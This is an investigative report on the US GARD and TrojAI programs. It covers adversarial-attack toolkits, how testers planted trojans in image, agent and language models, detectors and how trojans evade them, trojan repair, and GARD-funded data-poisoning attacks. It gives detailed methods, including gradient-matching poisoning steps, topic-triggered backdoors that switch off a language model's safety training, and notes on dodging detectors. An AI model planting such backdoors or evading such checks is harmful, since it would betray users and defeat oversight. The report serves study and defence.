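ART has a far larger following than Armory. Cankurt (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, counted more than 55 attacks and 30 defenses in the library. About 5,900 users had starred (bookmarked) it on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The latest version he listed dates from July 2025, after GARD had ended. VentureBeat reported that IBM had made ART work with models from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them.

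Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* lists 183 stars and 45 releases for the original Armory, and 227 downloads of its main package in a month. Nobody had contributed code in the year before the count. The last two releases fixed narrow bugs, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*. The developers now reserve the original for GARD's performers and direct everyone else to a successor, armory-library.

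The successor was still under development when Ecosyste.ms last recorded it, with 73 code contributions in a year, but it had only 18 stars and 61 downloads in a month. It covered less than its predecessor because it specialized in altered inputs and its developers had not yet added poisoning. It relied on version 1.15.1 of ART, while ART had reached 1.20.1 by July 2025.

These counts don't identify the users or their purposes, and one download can serve a whole laboratory. But they suggest that most people who wanted the attacks got them directly from ART, not through GARD's testbed. This limits how much of the tools' reach can be attributed to GARD, because IBM started the library and others also contributed to it.

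Researchers have kept using the datasets and models too. *AdvScene* (2026) cites APRICOT as a source of real patch photographs but objects that fixed pictures don't let researchers vary the viewpoint for the same patch. Several military studies used ART for their attacks.

### The handover to the Pentagon's AI office

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for the program, said that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had formed in 2022 to speed its adoption of AI. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* quotes him describing GARD's products as defenses that the military could customize for its own needs. He did not specify which tools DARPA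 had given the CDAO.

The later use of Armory and ART is easier to trace through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO program that develops software for testing AI. Armory's developers acknowledge an Army contract for JATIC as well as their DARPA contract. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM worked with JATIC to build HEART, the Hardened Extension of ART, with an emphasis on drones, surveillance and other military uses.

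HEART is a selection of ART's methods with additions for Pentagon testers. It can exchange models and data with other JATIC tools, and it has guides and an interface for people who write little code. Its developers group the attacks by how feasible they are in the physical world, what kind of change they make, and whether they need white-box access. The glossary describes GRAPHITE, a patch attack that limits the pattern's size and shape so that someone can apply it with stickers. GRAPHITE also accounts for changes in viewpoint and lighting, and can work when the attacker sees only the model's final answers. Version 0.4.0 added a black-box patch attack, according to a copy of the changelog kept by Safety, a software security company.

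The developers say HEART is for engineers who test and evaluate AI, although their term "operation-ready" could suggest use against an enemy. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* presents the work as strengthening American models against attack, and Turek spoke only of defense. None of these accounts mentions attacking another country's systems, and a testing program's use of the tools is not evidence that a body with an offensive mission has adopted them.

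HEART supplies some of the military context that GARD's rules had excluded. Its developers have selected the methods they consider essential for military testing and written a tutorial that uses a drone as its example. The library does not include the model an attacker would target, or that model's sensor and defenses. But it is on PyPI, the public index of Python software, so another country's military can download the same methods.

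## 2019 to 2026: TrojAI's deliberately compromised models

GARD could collect most of its attacks from published research, but TrojAI's testers had to build the models that performers would examine. Between June 2020 and December 2024, they built 27 sets of models for the program's test rounds. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in these sets, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

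NIST ran the tests. According to IARPA, the other test partners were the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. Four organizations led the performer teams: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International.

### How the testers planted trojans

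The testers planted most of the trojans by poisoning training data. For the early image rounds, their software placed traffic signs on street scenes, added a colored polygon to some of the pictures as a trigger, and changed the labels of those pictures.

The testers then added conditions that made the triggers harder to find. Some polygons worked on only one type of sign. To teach a model this condition, the testers put the same polygon on other signs and left those labels correct. Other triggers worked only in a certain position or color. A few were color filters covering the whole picture, which detectors that look for a small patch have trouble finding. One model could contain up to four triggers.

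In object detection, where a model finds and labels the objects in a picture, a trigger could make the model miss an object, misplace it, mislabel it or report one that wasn't there. In one example, the model finds every zebra in a herd except the one with the trigger patch. In another, the trigger lies in the middle of a traffic circle, where people might mistake it for public art. An attacker trying to hide a vehicle from surveillance software would want the effect in the zebra example.

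The testers also trained agents, models that choose a series of actions, by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. In the simplest task, an agent crosses a grid to a goal and must avoid squares of lava. An agent that reaches the goal at step $t$, out of at most $T$ steps, earns

$$R = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{T},$$

so arriving halfway through the allowed time earns 0.55. When the trigger was present, the testers rewarded the agent for entering the lava instead.

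The first trigger of this kind was a numerical change to everything the agent observed. An enemy would need access to the connection between the sensor and the model to use it. In a later version, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, a pattern that could occur in the grid by chance. The most realistic version simulated a wheeled robot that senses its surroundings with lidar, a kind of laser ranging. Its trigger was other objects flanking or following the robot, which made it drive toward an obstacle it normally avoided.

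IARPA describes the ideal trigger as something the adversary can control in the AI's operating environment. The movement of bystanders fits that description better than a polygon pasted into an image file. Reese and colleagues compare the robot's task to driving a car or steering an unmanned boat through a harbor, but the testers demonstrated this trigger only in a simple simulation.

For language models, the triggers were words or short phrases. Common phrases attract less attention than random words but are more likely to activate the trojan by accident. The first large language models in the program had memorized their triggers, which was a further weakness. One model, given the word "mercury", always continued with "laboratory thermometer", which completed its trigger phrase. In a later round, the testers taught models a general behavior instead of a fixed reply. When the trigger was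 present, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised a made-up product. It also composed advertisements that were not in its training data.

The cybersecurity models classified files or network traffic as harmful or harmless. Here the testers left all the labels correct and put the trigger only into harmless samples, so the model learned to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness. An attacker could then add the trigger to malicious software to get it past the model. The testers also made sure that the altered samples still corresponded to valid files or network packets.

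Reese and colleagues also cite BadEdit, a method from outside the program that inserts trojans by editing a trained model's weights. It needs only 15 ordinary samples and their poisoned counterparts. In many tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, its trojans worked nearly every time. TrojAI left out trojans in a model's architecture because a buyer can find them by comparing the model's structure with the published design.

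The testers' software therefore automates much of the work of making a trojaned model. NIST also wrote code that trains image classifiers to detailed specifications. This would save an attacker some engineering, but probably not much, because the image software generates images of traffic signs on streets, and someone with a military target would have to supply suitable data.

### The published models

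TrojAI's public training sets contain 8,770 models. The testers released fewer as the program went on, because a buyer who wants to check a model may have few similar ones for comparison. The last language-model round, which was about removing trojans, had a training set of two models.

In May 2025, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) added a second collection, made up of models that the testers had made but not used. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 of these, more than the total used in the rounds. Some were extras, and others had failed the program's standards for accuracy or attack success. NIST warns that they "might be poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose".

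Nobody is likely to deploy any of these models, and Reese and colleagues point out that trojans are specific to each model, so knowing the trigger for one doesn't help anyone attack another. The collection is more useful for practice, because someone designing a new trojan can train a detector on the labeled models and test the trojan against it. Teams had to register and name a contact at their institution to get an official score, but the models are public, so anyone can practice with them without a score.

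### Looking for traces in the weights

TrojAI-funded teams developed two main types of detector. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical traces of a trojan in a model's parameters without running the model. A typical detector computes statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean, maximum and spread, and is trained on many models labeled clean or trojaned to learn which combinations suggest a trojan.

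One trace of a trojan can appear in the model's final layer. If a trigger is meant to make the model label any picture "stop sign", that layer has to respond to a far wider range of evidence for that label than for the others. In many common designs, the positive weights in the "stop sign" row therefore add up to an unusually large total. A detector can add up each row and check whether one stands out.

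Under TrojAI's original scoring, teams spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' probabilities, so the program switched to AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Weight analysis did very well on small models. ICSI's detector scored 0.99 on networks that check PDF files for malicious code and took about ten minutes for the whole set. On a 2023 round with larger object detectors, it scored only 0.75 and took about 34 hours. A simpler method, which looks for individual weights that separate clean from trojaned models, scored at best 0.56 in that round, which is close to guessing.

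Model size is one likely reason. When ICSI kept the data and trigger type the same, detection became less accurate as the models grew. A small network has little spare capacity, so a trojan requires large changes to a few weights. In a large network, many tiny changes can have the same effect, each too small to distinguish from normal variation. The ICSI team was cautious about this explanation because larger models also yield more features, which require more labeled examples, and because some architectures hide trojans better than others.

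Detection also depends on how the model was trained. If an attacker starts from a public model, an inspector can subtract the original weights and examine what changed. A network trained from random starting values has no such reference, and its neurons can be in any order without affecting what it does. In one test on small digit classifiers trained this way, the simpler method's score rose from 0.54 to 0.87 after the researchers sorted the weights by size to remove the effect of neuron order.

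Weight analysis is of little use to an attacker, except as a test to evade, because the detector returns the probability that the model contains a trojan but doesn't reveal the trigger.

### Searching backward for the trigger

Trigger inversion does look for the trigger. The inspector takes a set of ordinary inputs, chooses a wrong answer, and searches for one small change that forces this answer on all of them. For images, a standard form of the search is

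$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\Big(f\big((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p\big),\,t\Big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are ordinary images, $f$ is the model and $t$ is the chosen wrong answer. The pattern $p$ holds the colors of the possible trigger. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term, based on the error $L$, is small when the model answers $t$ for all the altered images. The second term adds up the mask's values to penalize large patches, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The inspector uses the model's gradient to adjust $m$ and $p$ step by step.

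The search has to cover every possible wrong answer. Suppose a model recognizes 20 kinds of sign. For 19 of them, the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer covers a quarter of the picture, but for "speed limit" it covers only 2 percent. This suggests that somebody taught the model a shortcut to "speed limit", and the inspector now has a patch that exploits it.

Much of the performers' work aimed to speed up the search. K-Arm, a method from researchers at Purdue University and their partners, concentrates on the labels for which the patch is shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors were harder to scan because a picture contains many boxes and many possible wrong labels. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, and TrojAI's limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, from the same group, narrowed the search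 to the most promising boxes and finished in a few hundred seconds.

In the early image and text rounds, from June 2020 to September 2021, the best inversion detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.95. Both families have published results for these later rounds:

| Round | Best weight analysis (AUC) | Best trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Three language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
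| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a fixed lava grid, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agents in a random lava grid, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malicious network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Neither family was best everywhere, and both struggled with network traffic. SRI's detector, which had the perfect scores on the lava grids, measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its next action. Unlike a clean agent, a trojaned one may not avoid nearby lava. Reese and colleagues list the detector under inversion, although it doesn't reconstruct a trigger.

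Two teams also scored 1.00 in the first round on large language models, in April 2024. These scores seem to contradict Reese and colleagues' conclusion that large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible", but the test set had only 12 models, and they had memorized their triggers and replies word for word. The Purdue group's detector, BAIT, relies on this memorization. It tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model continues with near certainty, whatever the question. BAIT scored 0.98 in a wider test on 125 language models. A trojan that changes the meaning of an answer, or responds to a topic instead of a phrase, may have no fixed reply for BAIT to find.

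### When the search returns a usable attack

A successful inversion can give the inspector a working trigger, and anyone who has the trigger can use it. UNICORN, which handles patches, color filters and several other kinds of trigger, produced triggers that worked in an average of 95.6 percent of attempts on two standard sets of photographs. An intelligence service that obtained a rival's trojaned model could therefore exploit a trojan that somebody else had planted.

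Detectors for text models are less useful to an attacker than those for image models. PICCOLO, which ranked first in two TrojAI rounds on language tasks, looks for words that are likely to be in the trigger and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them, but doesn't try to recover the exact phrase. BAIT, the most effective detector for large language models, recovers the reply that the saboteur wanted, but not the phrase that produces it.

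Apart from the penalty on size, the formula is also close to the calculation for an adversarial patch that works on many pictures. A defender runs it for every wrong answer and looks for a suspiciously small result, while an attacker needs to run it for only one answer, such as "civilian vehicle", and can accept a larger patch. Both need a copy of the model to compute the gradients. An attacking state might steal one, recover one from a captured drone, or guess correctly that the other side built its system on a public model.

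Trigger inversion predates TrojAI, whose performers measured their methods against earlier ones. The program paid for faster searches and for versions that handle text, object detection and models that combine pictures with words. SRI's team published the code for two of its inversion methods. For an attacker who already has the target model, this code is probably more useful than any of the trojaned models. The attacker would still have to make the patch work through a camera, and Braunegg and colleagues found that patches lost much of their effect that way.

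### Weaknesses that nobody planted

The performers' scanners also reported triggers in clean models, as the U.S. Army Research Office had expected. Some of these natural trojans come from shortcuts in the training data. For example, if cows in the training pictures always stand on grass, a model may learn to use grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues conclude that attackers could exploit such weaknesses in the same way as planted triggers.

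Natural trojans caused many false alarms in the August 2020 image round, whose models were not adversarially trained. The testers later made models as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, partly so that a planted trigger would stand out.

The Purdue group built Ex-Ray to separate the two kinds. It starts with two classes, for example pictures of two men, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. Ex-Ray runs the model on both sets of pictures and looks for the smallest group of internal neurons that accounts for the difference. Copying the values of those neurons from Brian's pictures into the model's processing of Alex's should make the model answer "Brian", and copying them the other way should make it answer "Alex".

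Next, Ex-Ray takes a trigger found by another scanner that makes the model identify Alex as Brian. It finds the neurons responsible for the trigger's effect and compares them with the neurons that distinguish the two men. If the two groups overlap heavily, the trigger is acting on the ordinary difference between the men, as a picture of Brian's nose would, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. If they don't, the model has probably learned something unrelated to either face, and Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as planted.

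This filter improved overall accuracy by 17 to 41 percent for one existing scanner, 25 percent for a second, and 2 to 15 percent for a third, from SRI. These gains suggest that natural triggers had caused many of the scanners' mistakes. However, the figures measure how well Ex-Ray sorts triggers and don't show how many clean models have a weakness that attackers could exploit outside the laboratory.

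In object detection, ODSCAN found that patches computed to exploit ordinarily trained models could succeed more than half the time. The triggers it recovered from trojaned models often succeeded in only 50 to 70 percent of attempts, because those trojans responded only to a precise pattern. Since the patches could work about as well as these imperfect copies of planted triggers, ODSCAN needed an extra test to tell them apart.

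A defender filters out natural triggers to avoid rejecting a good model, but an attacker would keep them. If a shortcut comes from the training data, other models trained on the same data may have learned it too, so a trigger found on one model might work on another. That would help an attacker who can't obtain the target model. This is an inference from how natural trojans arise, and the results for Ex-Ray and ODSCAN don't test it. Both methods also had full access to the models.

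### Trojans that escape the detectors

The program's testers needed difficult cases, so they sometimes worked much as an attacker would. When they prepared a round on malicious Android apps, they compared several ways of choosing a trigger by running existing detectors on the results. The best detector scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the methods. SRI later scored 0.99 in that round, but performers could train on 120 examples from the same source, which a defender facing an unfamiliar trojan would not have.

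Detectors often did worse on unfamiliar models. NIST took the detectors submitted in three image rounds and tested each on the models from the other two. A detector that Arm's team built for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. The Purdue group's submissions became more general over time. An attacker would therefore do better to choose a kind of trigger that isn't in the published sets.

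NIST also studied which features of a model made its trojan hard to detect. For the February 2021 round, its researchers trained a simple decision tree to imitate each of 14 detectors and measured how much each feature shifted the detector's accuracy. The share of training pictures with the trigger mattered most, shifting accuracy by an average of about 8 percentage points, while the model's architecture hardly mattered.

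This is in principle a guide to hiding a trojan, though an unreliable one. Reese and colleagues write in one place that a larger share made detection harder, but elsewhere list smaller shares among the difficult cases. NIST also had only about 300 models to represent some 900 million possible combinations of settings.

Some researchers on the program also designed new trojans. They developed GRASP, a way of training a trojan so that gradient searches have trouble finding it. Those searches depend on how the model's output changes for inputs close to the trigger, and GRASP changes that behavior. The researchers reported that GRASP evaded gradient-based detectors without making the trojan less effective, and they presented it as a way to understand why inversion works. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the program's rule against developing trojans to evade detection.

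Keltin Grimes, a member of the test team at the Software Engineering Institute, and co-authors edited the weights of language models to plant trojans triggered by a topic, such as computer science. The topic can, for example, switch off the model's safety training. There is no single trigger phrase for a defender to search for. An attacker can apply methods like these to any suitable model, so they carry over to other models more easily than the published specimens do.

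### Removing a trojan

TrojAI took up repair because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. It scored each attempt by its fidelity, which combines how much of the trojan is gone with how much of the model's ability remains:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}\times\frac{C_1}{C_0}.$$

$A_0$ and $A_1$ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks. If a repair reduces attack success from 90 to 18 percent and accuracy from 80 to 76 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so fidelity depends only on how much of its ordinary-task score the model keeps.

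SRI's method worked well on image classifiers. It compares the model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects the activity before the model answers. Reese and colleagues give the method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for simply removing suspicious weights. But SRI had trained its method on 288 similar classifiers and had samples of the triggers for the trojaned ones. A real defender would rarely have such samples.

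Language models were much harder to repair. In the October 2024 round, with 21 models in the test set, the best fidelity was 0.52. After that repair, the triggers still worked in 66 percent of attempts on average. Another team reduced this to about 41 percent, but its repaired models scored only 25 percent on a four-choice test of general knowledge, the same as guessing. The other leading entries scored 52 to 59 percent.

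Reese and colleagues cite supporting evidence from outside the program. In some experiments, training trojaned language models on attacks made them better at recognizing their triggers, which hid the harmful behavior without removing it. They describe complete removal as unsolved for AI models in general, since a defender can't be sure that no part of the trojan remains. A trojan in a rival's language model might therefore remain useful to an attacker even after the rival has found it.

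### What government and industry faced in practice

Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up an AI red team or use a certification body to test models before critical use. They also recommend checking where data and models come from and monitoring models after deployment, because no single safeguard is enough. They write that the program's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, although fewer outside researchers took part than they had hoped.

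The concern was that someone could download a popular model from a public site, plant a trojan in it and upload the result under a similar name. Researchers have demonstrated this, but when the TrojAI team ran its detectors on models from public repositories, it found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because some detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar models.

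Known attackers have used simpler methods. Some have uploaded models containing ordinary malicious code, with no hidden trigger. Reese and colleagues also cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sabotaged its model training by tampering with code. Such an insider already has the access that an outside attacker would need for any of TrojAI's trojans to work.

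## 2020 to 2024: new attacks published under defensive grants

An attacker without an insider can still try to compromise a model through its training data, for instance by posting pictures online for the model's builders to collect. In 2020 and 2021, researchers working with Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, published three new attacks of this kind. All three papers acknowledge funding from GARD, although GARD's rules put new attacks out of scope.

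### Poisoning with correct labels

A clean-label attack changes the pictures in the training data too slightly for someone checking the data to notice, and leaves every label correct. An attacker could use one to make a luggage scanner pass a particular suitcase. The more obvious method is to add a picture of the suitcase with the label "safe", but a checker may notice the wrong label, and the attacker may have no control over the labels.

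Goldstein's group published such an attack in April 2018, ten months before DARPA's solicitation. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited the way a network reduces each picture to a list of numbers, its features, from which the last layer chooses a label. To make a model mistake one picture of a fish for a dog, the attacker starts from a picture of a dog and computes

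$$p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f$ gives a picture's features, $t$ is the fish picture and $b$ is the original dog picture. The first term pulls the altered picture's features toward those of the fish. The second keeps it looking like the original dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A human checker sees a dog and labels it "dog". When the victim retrains the last layer, the boundary between dogs and fish shifts to put the altered picture on the dog side, and the fish picture, which has similar features, ends up there too.

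This worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a single altered picture. The conditions favored the attacker because the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network and had fewer training pictures than that layer had weights. When the victim retrained every layer, training adjusted the earlier layers until the altered picture's features again resembled those of its own class. The attack then needed about 50 altered pictures, each with a faint overlay of the target, and succeeded at most 60 percent of the time. These networks also started from pretrained weights.

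Poisoning a network that starts from random weights is harder because the attacker has to foresee how the altered pictures will affect the whole course of training. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximates that effect using 24 partly trained networks. The attacker simulates two training steps in each, then works backward to find how each pixel affected the result. With 1 percent of the training pictures altered, the attack succeeded 40 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the network and the classes. In one variant, an attacker submits altered photos of himself to a face identification system so that it won't recognize him later. The researchers tested this on birds and airplanes, and it worked in at least 95 percent of trials, but they altered 10 percent of the data.

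All this took far more computing power than altering the input to a finished model. *MetaPoison* says this computing requirement "provides researchers time to design mitigation strategies". Five months later, members of the same group eliminated most of the requirement.

### How gradient matching works

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack called gradient matching. For each batch of pictures, training software computes how the error would change with each of the model's parameters, then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If an attacker could add a picture of an otter labeled "Labrador", these steps would teach the model that mistake. Gradient matching instead alters real pictures of Labradors so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction.

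The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Take a network that someone has already trained on clean data, and choose the target picture (the otter) and the wrong label ("Labrador").
2. Compute $g_t$, the gradient that would result from training on the otter with the wrong label. This is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, whereas the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient with respect to the input.
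3. Choose some Labrador pictures from the training data, change each one slightly, and compute $g_p$, the total gradient from training on them with their correct label.
4. Adjust the changes step by step to minimize

$$B=1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert},$$

while keeping the change to each pixel value below a fixed limit.

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $B$ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues took 250 such steps from each of eight random starting points and kept the best result.

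A model with only two parameters shows why this works. Let $g_t=(3,4)$, and suppose the unaltered Labrador pictures give $g_p=(4,-3)$. The two are at right angles, so $B=1$ and training on these pictures doesn't help the attacker. After the attacker alters the pictures, they give $g_p=(4,3)$. The cosine is now $(12+12)/(5\times5)=0.96$, and $B$ falls to 0.04. When the victim takes a training step of size 0.01, the parameters move by $-0.01\times(4,3)$. The error on "this otter is a Labrador" changes by roughly $-0.01\times(3\times4+4\times3)=-0.24$. The model is now more likely to label the otter a Labrador, even though the otter isn't in its training data.

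The attacker matches the gradients for one set of parameters, but the victim's parameters change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues proved that the error on the attacker's chosen answer keeps falling if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough. They could not prove that the gradients stay aligned, but in the network they measured, the alignment remained positive throughout training on poisoned data. In a clean network, it was negative.

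A bigger obstacle was that many developers randomly shift and flip their pictures during training, which cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 32.5 percent in one test. The rate rose to 91 percent when the attacker applied the same kinds of shifts and flips while computing the changes.

### What the attacker must control and know

The researchers altered 1 percent of the pictures in a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, changing each by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps. ResNet-18, a common image network, then made the mistake they had chosen 90 percent of the time. The objective from *Poison Frogs* succeeded about 1 percent of the time under the same conditions. Gradient matching worked in 45 percent of trials on a separate benchmark with a limit of 8 steps.

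They also attacked networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Altering 0.05 percent of the photographs by at most 8 steps succeeded in eight of ten trials. All the altered pictures come from a single category, and an average category makes up only 0.1 percent of ImageNet, so the attacker has to alter about half of all the pictures of, say, Labradors. That may be feasible if the victim collects a rare category from a few websites, but it requires much more access than one would expect from the 0.05 percent figure.

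Computing time was no longer a serious barrier. Geiping and colleagues computed the ImageNet poisons in less than four hours of graphics processor time, and estimated that the method in *MetaPoison* would have taken more than 500 days. They used trained networks that anyone can download, so an attacker wouldn't have to train one.

In most of their tests, the attacker knew the design of the victim's network but not its starting weights or the order of the training pictures. The attack worked less often when the attacker had the wrong design. Pictures computed for ResNet-18 worked 36 percent of the time on MobileNet-V2, a fairly similar network, and 8 percent of the time on VGG11, a less similar one. Using a mixture of all three designs to compute the pictures raised the rate on VGG11 to 35 percent. The researchers also tried one case on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains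 models without revealing their design. They allowed changes of up to 32 steps, and the model classified the otter as a Labrador in one of five attempts.

The main difficulty for a military attacker is that the method targets one exact picture. In Geiping and colleagues' luggage example, the attacker would have to know in advance what the scanner's image of the suitcase will look like. An enemy can't know which frame a drone's camera will record, and the researchers didn't test the attack on new pictures of the same object in these experiments.

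### Adding a trigger

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) removed this restriction in *Sleeper Agent* by using gradient matching to plant a trojan. They computed the attacker's gradient from many pictures of one class, such as dogs, each with a small colored patch and the wrong label "cat". They then altered real pictures of cats so that their gradient would match it. A model trained on those cats recognizes ordinary dogs but tends to classify any dog with the patch as a cat. Inspecting the training data can't reveal the patch because it never appears there.

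Two refinements together raised the success rate on the small photographs from 34 to 85 percent. First, the attacker alters the pictures with the largest gradients, since these affect training most. Second, the attacker pauses several times to retrain a network on the partly altered data, so that the changes suit a model that has been learning from them. The rate fell to 25 percent when the attacker altered 50 pictures instead of 500, and to 37 percent when the permitted change was halved to 8 steps. On ImageNet, with 0.05 percent of the pictures altered, the rate was 44 percent.

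Souri and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know the design of the victim's network. Pictures computed on one network worked about 30 percent of the time on networks of other designs, and pictures computed on a mixture of designs worked 54 percent of the time. The researchers call this black-box access, but it is closer to blind access because the attacker doesn't query the victim's network. The attacker did train on the same photographs as the victim, an advantage that an enemy might lack.

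They then tried the attack against existing defenses, with 1 percent of the small photographs altered:

| Defense | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 92% |
| Neural Cleanse (searches the model for a trigger) | 85% | 92% |
| Mixup (blends training pictures together) | 70% | 91% |
| STRIP (overlays each input with other pictures and checks the answers) | 63% | 92% |
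| Spectral signatures (removes statistically unusual training pictures) | 37% | 90% |
| Activation clustering (looks for unusual groups in the model's internal activity) | 15% | 72% |
| Differentially private training (limits the influence of each picture) | 13% | 70% |

The two defenses that nearly stopped the attack lowered the model's accuracy by at least 20 points, which few users would accept. Neural Cleanse, an early trigger inversion method, didn't flag the affected class in any trial, but these results don't show how well TrojAI's later detectors would have worked.

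The researchers added the patches digitally, so their results don't show whether the attack works through a camera. They also warned that it worked on anywhere from a few patched pictures to almost all of them, depending on the classes involved. Still, a trigger that works on unfamiliar pictures of a whole class is much closer to what a military attacker would need than one that works on a single picture.

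### Who paid for the attacks

Each of the three papers names GARD together with several other funders:

| Paper | New attack | Other funders named |
|---|---|---|
| *MetaPoison* | Clean-label poisoning of networks trained from scratch | DARPA's QED for RML program, Office of Naval Research, Air Force Office of Scientific Research, National Science Foundation, Sloan Foundation, Maryland Procurement Office |
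| Geiping and colleagues | Gradient matching | QED for RML, DARPA's Young Faculty Award, National Science Foundation, Office of Naval Research, Army Research Office, a Pentagon supercomputing program |
| Souri and colleagues | Gradient matching with a trigger | DARPA's Young Faculty Award, Office of Naval Research, National Science Foundation, JP Morgan Chase, Capital One |

The link to GARD is stronger in some papers than in others. *MetaPoison* lists GARD as one of five sources of support for Goldstein and his students. Geiping and colleagues credit GARD with supporting the work itself. Souri and colleagues do the same and give two GARD contract numbers, one of which includes the number of DARPA's 2019 solicitation. None of the papers specifies which work each grant funded, so it is impossible to tell how much of any attack GARD paid for.

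A fourth paper from the same circle, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), has no confirmed link to GARD but makes GARD's tools more useful to an attacker. It reports that adversarial examples designed to fool trained models damage training more than recent methods made for poisoning. Someone with a library of attacks on trained models, such as ART, could therefore also use it to prepare poisoned data. But this poisoning makes the victim's model do badly on ordinary pictures, which is easier to notice than a single planted mistake.

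New attacks with some connection to the two programs continued to appear through 2024, including the one by Xu and colleagues, which DARPA partly funded. Reese and colleagues attribute the GRASP trojan to TrojAI researchers, but that does not establish which grant paid for it.

### Why GARD's rule didn't prevent them

The rule covered novel attacks "for use in advancing their research", in DARPA's words. The three papers seem to conflict with it because each paper's main contribution is a new attack.

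Athalye and colleagues had insisted that defenses be tested against adaptive attacks, which could justify building an attack to test a performer's own new defense, but none of the three papers proposes one. Geiping and colleagues and Souri and colleagues instead tested existing defenses to show that they failed or reduced accuracy too much. A looser version of the argument is more plausible, because the group also worked on defenses and needed strong attacks to test them. Some of its members had recommended mixing training images to stop poisoning, and Souri and colleagues found that their attack still worked 70 percent of the time against mixup, a defense of this kind.

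The best-documented explanation is that the research groups also had other funders. A group with half a dozen grants may use mainly one of them to develop an attack and acknowledge them all. This could easily account for *MetaPoison*, where the acknowledgment is about people. It is less convincing for Souri and colleagues, who list GARD first, with its contract numbers.

The rule can also be read narrowly, as barring performers only from inventing attacks as tools for their own defensive research, not from publishing an attack as a discovery in its own right. DARPA wanted GARD's theory teams to identify the main causes of machine learning's vulnerabilities, and demonstrating a new vulnerability is one way to start. According to *MetaPoison*, no earlier clean-label attack had worked on networks trained from scratch, so a team studying that problem could also have used the clause that allowed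 renegotiation when there were too few published attacks. But neither the solicitation nor the papers show that DARPA accepted the narrow reading or changed any team's terms.

The rule may have mattered little once a paper was public. DARPA told the testbed team to keep its library current and made no exception for attacks by GARD's own performers. Armory came to include the method of Geiping and colleagues, which GARD had partly funded, and the method became one of the published attacks on which GARD could rely.

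### Would the attacks exist without GARD?

*Poison Frogs* shows that the group was already developing clean-label attacks before GARD. It published another, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, in May 2019, three months after the solicitation but before December 1, 2019, the start date DARPA told bidders to assume. This attack surrounds the target with several altered pictures in feature space instead of moving one picture on top of it, which makes it more likely to work on a network the attacker has never seen. With five altered pictures added to a small retraining set, it succeeded about half the time or more on most of the networks tested, provided the victim retrained only the last layer.

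The Office of Naval Research and two DARPA programs helped fund that paper, but GARD did not. American defense agencies were therefore already supporting this research, and might have continued to do so without GARD.

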